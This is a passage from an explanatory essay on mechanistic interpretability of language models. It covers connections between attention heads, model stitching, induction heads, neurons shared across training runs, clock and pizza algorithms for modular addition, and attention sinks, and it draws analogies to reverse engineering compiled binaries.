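| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

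Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the copying and raised the loss by at most 0.2. The chosen directions are therefore important in all six models, but it is less certain that they are important specifically for copying. Deleting them raised the Pythia models' loss by 8 or 9 nats, which leaves those models barely able to predict anything, since guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The evidence is stronger for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, where deleting the chosen directions removed most of the copying and did much less damage to predictions of ordinary text. Wang left a seventh model out of this test because deleting random directions was enough to remove 60% to 98% of its copying.

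A more general limitation, which Wang acknowledges, is that the map shows which connections the weights permit but not which ones the model uses on a given text. A list of every function that writes to a register and every function that reads from it would have the same limitation, since many of those functions never run one after the other.

### The same head with different inputs

To find out which connections a model uses, researchers have to run it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed a method, ACC++, that traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run. For a head that attends from one token to another, it works as follows:

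1. Split the stream at both tokens into the contributions of earlier parts of the model.
2. Split each contribution along the directions that the head's QK matrix reads.
3. Rank the resulting pieces by their effect on the head's attention.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pieces one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals.

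Most of the signals occupied a single direction, as in the earlier work on GPT-2. But the circuits depended on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two groups by whether the indirect object came first ("Mary and John ... John gave") or second ("John and Mary ... John gave"). In Pythia-160m, they fell into smaller groups, each from prompts with similar wording.

Name mover 9.9 belongs to both of GPT-2's groups but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, several heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the GPT-2 signals had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 31% for Gemma-2 2B, a larger model.

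A change of sign in a single channel may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Their combined signals point in roughly opposite directions, which could happen if one channel carried opposite values. Merullo and colleagues found such a channel, in which the sign determines whether the name mover avoids the first name or the second. But sign is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the groups also differ in which heads supply the signals and what those signals respond to elsewhere.

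Franco and colleagues then traced the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using a multilingual model called mGPT. The same heads took part in every language, but some signals between them were specific to one language. Spanish and Portuguese shared more signals than the other pairs did. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only six pairs of languages to compare.

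How a GPT-2 head receives information can vary with the type of sentence, whereas a calling convention stays the same whatever data is passed. Knowing how a head receives information on one type of sentence is therefore much less useful for predicting how it will receive information on another.

### Joining halves of two networks

Separately produced parts should be compatible if they share a convention, as object files are when they follow the same ABI. Researchers can test whether two trained networks share a convention by joining the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other and checking whether the combined network works.

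Joining the lower half of one network directly to the upper half of another doesn't work. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that it would fail even if the second network were a copy of the first with its neurons in a different order. They instead used model stitching, which puts a simple, mostly linear layer at the junction and trains only that layer. For pairs of image classifiers that differed in their random seeds, the stitched networks made at most about 3% more errors than the originals, wherever they were joined. The added layer could not account for this accuracy alone, because stitching an untrained lower half to a trained upper half gave poor results, especially at later layers.

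This suggests that the two networks had learned much the same information but stored it in different coordinates. However, in *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) successfully connected a late layer of one small image classifier to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the added layer sometimes finds an input that differs from what the receiving network normally gets but still leads to the right answer. A successful join is therefore weaker evidence of similar representations than it first appears.

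Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They trained a linear map with a constant offset to reproduce one language model's residual stream activations from another's, rather than to produce good predictions. The models in each pair came from the same family and had the same kind of training data.

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Loss of the joined model | Loss of the model that supplied the upper layers |
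|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | 3.99 | 3.14 |
| Pythia-160m | Pythia-70m | 4.21 | 3.60 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 3.28 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.73 | 2.52 |

The joined models could clearly still predict text, but none matched the better model of its pair, and most did worse than either.

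In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tried a harder combination, joining a Pythia transformer to an RWKV model, which processes text with a running state instead of ordinary attention. They chose models with the same tokenizer, number of layers and stream width. They trained one adapter and used it for joins at any layer. With the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from RWKV's alone. However, no combination matched Pythia, and predictions became much worse on Wikipedia articles, a kind of text the adapter had not seen in training.

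Networks with a common origin don't need an adapter. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how further training changes language models, joined the original and further-trained versions of the same models and passed the residual stream between them unchanged. It reports that this generally left the models' judgments intact, although some of the hybrids didn't behave like a mixture of the two versions. Both versions had started from the same weights, so the further-trained version kept the original's coordinates.

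Software sometimes needs adapters too, such as when Linux code calls a function compiled for Windows. A short wrapper can copy `rdx` to `r8`, `rsi` to `rdx` and `rdi` to `rcx`, and reserve the 32 bytes of stack that Windows functions require. A programmer can write this wrapper from the two published calling conventions, and it will work for any function with three integer arguments. Researchers can't write a stitching layer from documents, so they have to run both networks on the same text, fit the layer to the results, and repeat this for each new pair.

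### The token vocabulary

Engineers fix one interface of a language model before training by choosing a tokenizer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number. The model must take these numbers as input and output a score for each token in the vocabulary. Two models with the same tokenizer can therefore exchange tokens directly, and models with different tokenizers can still exchange text.

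The agreement covers only the numbers. Each model learns its own embedding vector for every token, so one model's vector for "Mary" has no meaning in another. Still, a shared vocabulary makes stitching easier. Kotama and colleagues could pair the streams of their two models position by position only because both models split the text into the same tokens.

The vocabulary is fixed for the same reason as a calling convention. Programs that training can't change depend on it, such as the software that prepares the model's input and displays its output. The layers have no such boundary between them, because training adjusts them all together. In this respect, they resemble the functions in a single source file when all of them are private, where a compiler can also depart from the ABI.

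### The four questions applied to signals between heads

The transformer's designers gave every attention head a query, a key and a value input, and connected all the heads through one residual stream. Training determines which directions in the stream carry which signals. Every standard transformer shares the designers' choices, but the directions are specific to one model and its descendants, and some of the signals change with the wording or language of the prompt. In all seven models that Wang mapped, most pairs of heads were either more strongly or more weakly connected than chance would predict.

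Scoring all the connections took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. Interpreting a connection takes far more work. Merullo and colleagues could recognize the inhibition signal largely because an earlier team had already traced the circuit by hand.

An analyst can infer from a high score that a later head can read what an earlier one writes, but not whether it does so on a particular input or what the signal means. A score of zero means the later head can't read the earlier one's output directly on any input, although another part of the model might still relay it.

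## Induction heads and other parts that recur between models

GPT-2's heads exchange signals along directions specific to that model and its descendants, but many models have heads that do similar jobs. If these heads are similar enough, an analyst could recognize them, like library functions, instead of working each one out again. The strongest candidate is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

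### Two heads that complete a repeated pattern

Suppose a text contains the tokens "Mrs", "Durs", "ley", "saw" and "Durs", and the model has to predict the next one. "Ley" is a good guess, because it followed "Durs" before. A programmer could write this rule as a short C function:

```
int after_last_match(const int *tokens, int i) {
    for (int j = i; j > 0; j--)
        if (tokens[j - 1] == tokens[i])
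            return tokens[j];
    return -1;                 // no earlier occurrence
}
```

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers of a transformer can do this. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there into a separate part of the residual stream.

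| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | Durs | "Mrs" came before |
| 3 | ley | "Durs" came before |
| 4 | saw | "ley" came before |
| 5 | Durs | "saw" came before |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query comes from the current token, "Durs", while its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches the key at position 3, so the head attends to that position. Its OV matrix copies the token there, which makes "ley" more likely.

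This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so the head is more like a function with arguments than a table of common word pairs. Unlike the C function, which returns only the most recent match, a head can spread its attention over several matches.

A single ordinary head can't do the job, because its score for position 3 depends only on the streams at positions 3 and 5. Unless an earlier head has copied it there, the stream at position 3 contains nothing about the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that every head could mix each position's key with the one before it:

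```
new key at j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)
```

Training sets the number s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and benefited little from more preceding text. With the changed keys, one-layer models benefited much more from it, and models with two or more layers began to benefit from it earlier in training.

In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of a different mechanism. An earlier head attends from the second "Durs" to the first and copies its position, 2. The induction head adds one and attends to position 3. This produces the same behaviour, but a test that searched the weights only for a connection to a previous-token head would miss this mechanism.

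### Testing a head on random tokens

Olsson and colleagues could recognize induction heads from the weights of small models without MLP layers, but not from those of larger, ordinary transformers. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). They used random tokens because, in ordinary text, a head might attend to "ley" merely because it is a plausible continuation of "Durs".

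Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Position 50 + i repeats position i, so an induction head should attend from there to position i + 1. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that it gives to these positions:

```
score = (1/50) · sum over i from 1 to 50 of A(50 + i, i + 1)
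```

Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's score over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always attended only to the expected token would score 1, and one that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) repeated each sequence four times when scoring heads. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of the heads scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98. No natural cut-off separates these heads from the rest. Yin and Steinhardt count the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads, which would select some heads even in a model with no induction heads.

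The 2024 paper measured only attention, arguing that a high prefix-matching score is specific enough. Olsson and colleagues' results suggest that this can fail in large models. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the expected token but lowered its score. A test that ignored copying would label these heads as induction heads even though they have the opposite effect, much as a FLIRT pattern that stopped too early would match both `toupper` and `tolower`.

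### Where the test finds induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. All the models with more than one layer formed induction heads, which appeared abruptly early in training, mostly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. That is perhaps 1% to 2% of a large model's training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4.

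Each model had only one training run, and all models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The agreement between models is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of size and architecture than about the effects of chance differences between training runs. But some of the small models learned from a different dataset, consisting only of books, and developed induction heads in the same way.

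Two outside researchers added evidence from other models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in the two-layer models his group trained. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, including head 20 in layer 21 of the largest GPT-2.

The location of induction heads varies between models. In small models without MLP layers, they formed in the last layer, whereas in transformers with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half of the layers. An analyst therefore has to test all the heads in each new model, as IDA has to search each new program for library functions.

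The same test works on speech. The language model SpiritLM processes both text tokens and tokens representing short pieces of sound. According to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), high-scoring heads were distributed through the model in much the same way whether the test used random text, random speech tokens or a mixture, though the scores varied.

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a running state of fixed size from one token to the next. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mamba has no explicit attention heads, so an analyst can't score them directly. But *Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit in Mamba that completes repeated patterns in a similar way. The function can recur in an architecture where the test for it no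 longer applies, just as a C library function compiled for another processor no longer matches its FLIRT signature.

### What a match leaves out

The induction test checks a head's behaviour on one unusual kind of input, random tokens, whereas a FLIRT signature matches stored bytes. The test is more tolerant because a head can pass with any weights that produce the right behaviour. But random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the test can't show how a head handles either.

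Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that passed the test and also did more abstract work:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head was tested on the same sentence in English, French and German. As the model went through one version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, even where the word order differed. The pattern-matching head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. After each colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type.

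These might be separate jobs, or literal copying might be a special case of a more general job, in which the head finds something similar to the current token and copies what followed it. The prefix-matching score can't show which explanation is correct, and it distinguishes the three heads poorly, since the one that translates scores higher than the one that copies literally.

Scherlis's group measured how much the usual description of induction heads leaves out in Redwood's two-layer models. They replaced a head's attention with an idealized rule and checked how much of the head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. Always attending to the previous token preserved 99% of a previous-token head's contribution. For an induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token if there were none, preserved about 65%. Adding matches of two consecutive tokens preserved another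 10%.

Even in a very small model, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution depended on attention that this description didn't cover. The label "induction head" is useful, but it describes only the head's best-known behaviour and is less complete than a library function's documentation.

### How much the model depends on these heads

In-context learning is learning from text in the prompt without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. Their evidence was strong for small models without MLP layers, where removing the heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, their evidence was mainly that the heads and in-context learning appeared together.

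They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which the model answers a new question after seeing several worked examples in the prompt. The 2024 paper on pattern matching found evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning too. Removing a small share of them reduced few-shot performance by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

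Yin and Steinhardt found that this result was partly due to an overlap with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output when the examples are correct, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

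Of the 12 models studied, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, seven had no overlap between the top 2% of function-vector heads and the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so removing a large group of induction heads also removed some function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads caused much more damage. In models above 345 million parameters, predictions of later tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew.

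*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in ordinary transformers, models that gained layers during training, and models that run some layers repeatedly. The last two kinds relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformers did.

Induction heads still matter a great deal for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the prompt. Without any induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

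A higher score on the induction test doesn't necessarily mean that a model depends more on its induction heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added artificial snippets to some models' training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. These models developed more induction-head activity than models trained with the same amount of computation on natural text alone, but they were not consistently better at few-shot tasks. When Sabry and Belz removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, performance fell most in the models trained only on natural text. The other models had apparently spread induction over more heads, some of them redundant.

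Unlike a library function in a finished binary, a head can change what it does as training continues, so the label may also stop fitting. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, and that none had changed in the other direction. They suggest that copying helps a model learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

### Neurons shared between training runs

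Induction heads might be a rare example of a part that recurs between models. Parts are most likely to recur between models that have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared individual MLP neurons between such models, using five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most highly with its own. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons' activations always rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

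With thousands of candidates, some fairly high correlations will occur by chance. To estimate how high, the researchers repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, which preserves nearly all the information but removes any special role for individual neurons. They then averaged the difference over the four other models:

```
excess correlation = average of (best match among neurons
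                                 − best match among random mixtures)
```

Suppose a neuron's correlation averages 0.85 with its best matches and 0.25 with the random mixtures. Its excess correlation is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues used to call a neuron universal. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160m (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). This may be because larger models share fewer neurons, but the researchers would need more models trained from several seeds to test this.

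Many of the shared neurons have functions that are easy to describe. The most common kind responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, a comma in the previous position, negation, or places in Canada. At least one neuron passed the threshold for 18 of the 26 letters. Because the researchers looked for functions with simple descriptions, they may have left some shared neurons unclassified.

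Some patterns in the weights recur between models even when individual neurons don't match. From about halfway through GPT-2 medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related group of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that lower the scores of such groups become much more common. This pattern appeared in all five versions of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random seed, and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. An analyst could use it to guess what kinds of neurons a layer contains, but not what a particular neuron does.

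### When the shared neurons appear

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined the five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens and three thresholds.

| Training steps | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

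These shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's because Nandan and colleagues compared one pair of models at a time and averaged the resulting percentages. Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged each neuron's correlations over four models before applying the threshold.

More than 80% of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint also passed at a later one, and over 90% did in the last two layers. Most of the eventual share was already present at the earliest checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so the study doesn't show when these neurons first appeared.

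Nandan and colleagues report that removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while removing all the others, about 95% of the total, had little effect. They don't explain how a model could predict text almost normally without that 95%, so this comparison needs independent confirmation.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs using maps that group tokens by how the parts of a model respond to them. The maps had much the same overall shape for every seed, but one structure, which the paper calls the spacing fin, developed through different stages in different runs.

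### Overlap between different models

Two models can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, so they can share features even when few of their neurons match. Comparisons of features find more overlap than comparisons of neurons. Junxuan Wang and colleagues reported that most of the features they examined in a transformer had a similar counterpart in Mamba. Nandan and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2025), who found significant alignment between the features of separately trained language models.

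Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For constructs such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used the construct and 50 that contained the same keyword elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam then took the neurons that always responded to the construct and measured what share of them did not respond when the keyword appeared without it.

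The rankings of constructs by share were moderately correlated between Qwen and DeepSeek, at 0.638 for 58 Python constructs and 0.673 for 57 Rust constructs. But in both programming languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek.

This agreement is weaker than a match between parts, because two models can rank constructs in the same order and still process them differently. Wilam also compared only two models. But the result is useful to anyone building a catalogue, because it implies that a description locating a concept in layer 18, for example, probably won't transfer to another model, even if the concept does.

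### Two ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on modular addition provide the best-known evidence against a simple catalogue of shared parts. Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, the modulus, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers like this task because a small network can learn it perfectly and they can work out the network's algorithm from its weights.

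Networks often represent the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Write w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30° on a 12-hour clock. The number a is then at the point (cos wa, sin wa). One way to add two numbers is to add their angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

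score for answer c = cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The score is highest when c is the right answer. For 9 + 5, the angles 270° and 150° add up to 420°. This is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the clock algorithm and found that some networks use a different one, the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is at 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, on the edge. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines divide the circle into slices like a pizza.

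```
score for answer c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))
```

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0 when the two numbers are exactly opposite. The midpoints for 8 + 2 and 7 + 1 are both at the centre of the clock, so this circle doesn't determine whether the answer is 10 or 8. Networks use several circles with different spacings, so numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

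An analyst can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could change which algorithm it learned. Some networks used several algorithms in parallel, and others used more complicated ones.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They described one general algorithm, based on the mathematics of symmetry, and found it consistently in their networks. But the version a network learned, and the order in which its parts developed, varied between runs. For instance, two networks doing modular addition can use circles with different spacings and still give the same answers. Gurnee and colleagues describe these results as mixed evidence for universality.

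### One algorithm or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that researchers had mistaken variations on one algorithm for different algorithms. They compare the shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it could be 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8.

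On this account, each group of neurons in a modular addition network provides a similar, approximate clue. Each circle favours some candidate answers over others, depending on its spacing, and only the right answer scores well on all the circles. Clock and pizza networks produce their clues differently but combine them in the same way. McCracken and colleagues report that this description fits both transformers and networks made only of MLP layers, and that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

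The two readings are compatible because they concern different levels of comparison. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that give the same outputs, use the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same work. Clock and pizza networks give the same outputs, and whether they use the same steps depends on how much detail counts as part of a step. Programmers can likewise describe two sorting routines as different algorithms or as two examples of dividing a list into smaller lists.

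If the variants count as different algorithms, a signature library needs a separate signature for each, much as Hex-Rays made separate files for different compilers. A signature based only on clock networks would miss pizza networks. Training can also produce mixtures and variants that nobody has catalogued.

If the abstract algorithm is what matters, a single test could look for groups of neurons that each narrow down the possible answers. This test would recognize more networks, but it would not show which circles a network used or how the network combined the two inputs. An analyst would have to work out those details separately to edit the network or predict which inputs produce a weak signal.

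The abstract reading therefore supports tolerant matching, as in BSim, more than exact signatures. It is also unclear how far a lesson from modular addition applies to language models. Modular addition is symmetric, so a network has many equally good solutions. Training on ordinary text may favour one solution more strongly for some jobs and allow even more variation for others.

### The four questions applied to recurring parts

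Induction heads form because designers give models attention and more than one layer, ordinary text contains many repetitions, and training makes use of both. Lieberum suggested that how easily a model learns induction depends mainly on how useful induction is for the data. Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because Sabry and Belz also trained models on snippets whose second half was reversed, and the scores for copying backwards stayed close to zero.

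Induction heads recur across seeds, sizes, datasets and several model families, but their layer, mechanism and importance vary. Individual neurons recur much less often, even when only the seed changes. Function-vector heads become more important in larger models, which Yin and Steinhardt treat as a reason to doubt strong claims of universality. A part can be present in both a small and a large model but be more useful in one of them.

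The prefix-matching test needs only short runs on random tokens, so researchers can apply it to a new model without collecting text. Matching neurons takes far more work. For each pair of GPT-2 medium models, Gurnee and colleagues had to compare about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons over 100 million tokens. Neither test needs a copy of the original part, but both require running the model, whereas FLIRT does not require running the program.

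An analyst can infer from a high prefix-matching score that a head will attend to the expected token in repeated random text, and probably in much ordinary repeated text too. If the head also passes the copying test, it makes that token more likely. The analyst would need further experiments, on the text that matters to them, to learn whether the head does anything else and whether the model would perform worse without it.

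## Heavy attention to the first token: regularities left by architecture and optimizer

Induction heads recur because ordinary text contains many repetitions. Other regularities recur regardless of what a network learns to do, because they come from its architecture or its optimizer. The idioms that compilers use for common operations are a similar regularity in compiled programs.

### An idiom for zero

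Optimizing compilers usually set the register `eax` to zero with `xor eax, eax` instead of the more obvious `mov eax, 0`. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so a number XORed with itself gives 0. Godbolt (2025), in *Why xor eax, eax?*, explains that the XOR instruction takes two bytes instead of five, because the `mov` instruction has to contain a four-byte zero. GCC emits the `mov` at its first optimization level and the XOR at the next.

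An analyst who doesn't know that the idiom just sets `eax` to 0 can waste a lot of time on it. When Godbolt worked with the 6502, a much older processor, an XOR was a sure sign of either encryption or graphics code. Somebody who read a modern program that way would suspect encryption everywhere.

An idiom can also reveal who wrote the code without revealing what the code is for. In Microsoft's *xor'ing a register with itself is the idiom for zeroing it out* (2026), the Windows developer Raymond Chen points out that `sub eax, eax` is just as short and fast as `xor eax, eax`. He suspects XOR became the standard because it had a small early lead and other people copied it. One of his former colleagues preferred `sub`, and Chen could recognize that colleague's assembly code by it.

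### A head with nothing to copy

The best candidate for an idiom in transformers comes from softmax. For four positions with scores s_1 to s_4, it gives position j the weight:

```
A(j) = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3) + exp(s_4))
```

A head's attention weights always add up to one and depend only on the differences between scores. Four scores of −100 give the same weights as four scores of 0, 0.25 each. A head therefore can't ignore every position, even if none contains anything useful. It can come close by attending to a token whose value vector, the vector the head copies from that token, is small.

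Suppose one entry of the value vectors is 0.1, 4, 6 and −2 at the four positions. The table shows what the head copies for three sets of scores.

| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.03 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.980, 0.007, 0.007, 0.007 | 0.15 |
| 5, 0, 9, 0 | 0.018, 0.000, 0.982, 0.000 | 5.89 |

When all positions have equal attention scores, the head adds an average of unrelated values to the residual stream. A score of 5 for the first position reduces the head's output to nearly zero. If position 3 then matches the head's query and scores 9, it outweighs the first position, and the head copies the 6 from position 3.

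In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a real head that works this way, in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply; otherwise it attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the beginning marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. They compare the head to an if-else statement whose "else" does almost nothing. The idealized induction head in Redwood's tests had the same default.

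### How common these sinks are

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process very long texts while storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B failed completely, with a perplexity of 5,158 on a book. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, at 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning.

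Xiao and colleagues proposed that models use the first tokens as a default target for attention because every later token can attend to them. A token in the middle of a text can't be a default for the whole sequence, because the tokens before it can't attend to it.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. The table shows the percentage of such heads.

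| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

The last column is explained by the fact that the other three models, unlike GPT-2, don't add a position vector to each token. A repeated token therefore has the same residual stream at every position, so every copy looks like a first token and the attention spreads over all of them.

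Sinks also occur in models as small as Pythia-14M. Using a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Sink strength varies between heads. According to *Surgery* (2026), the first head in the last layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct has a strong sink, and the first head in the first layer has a weak one.

### A few enormous numbers

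Sinks usually occur together with a few extremely large values in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls a value massive if it is above 100 and around 1,000 or more times the median. In a short text, LLaMA2-7B had at most four such values among about 40,000. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They emerged in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

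Setting these four values to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on several tests from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero had no such effect. But replacing the massive values with their averages over many texts left accuracy unchanged, so the model depends on them as constants that carry almost no information about the particular text.

These large entries affect attention because the model rescales the stream before each layer. If two entries are thousands of times larger than the rest, they make up nearly all of the rescaled vector. Every head then receives almost the same vector for that token, whatever the text, and training can adjust the head's queries to match it. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B were short but pointed in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, which was enough to attract those tokens' attention.

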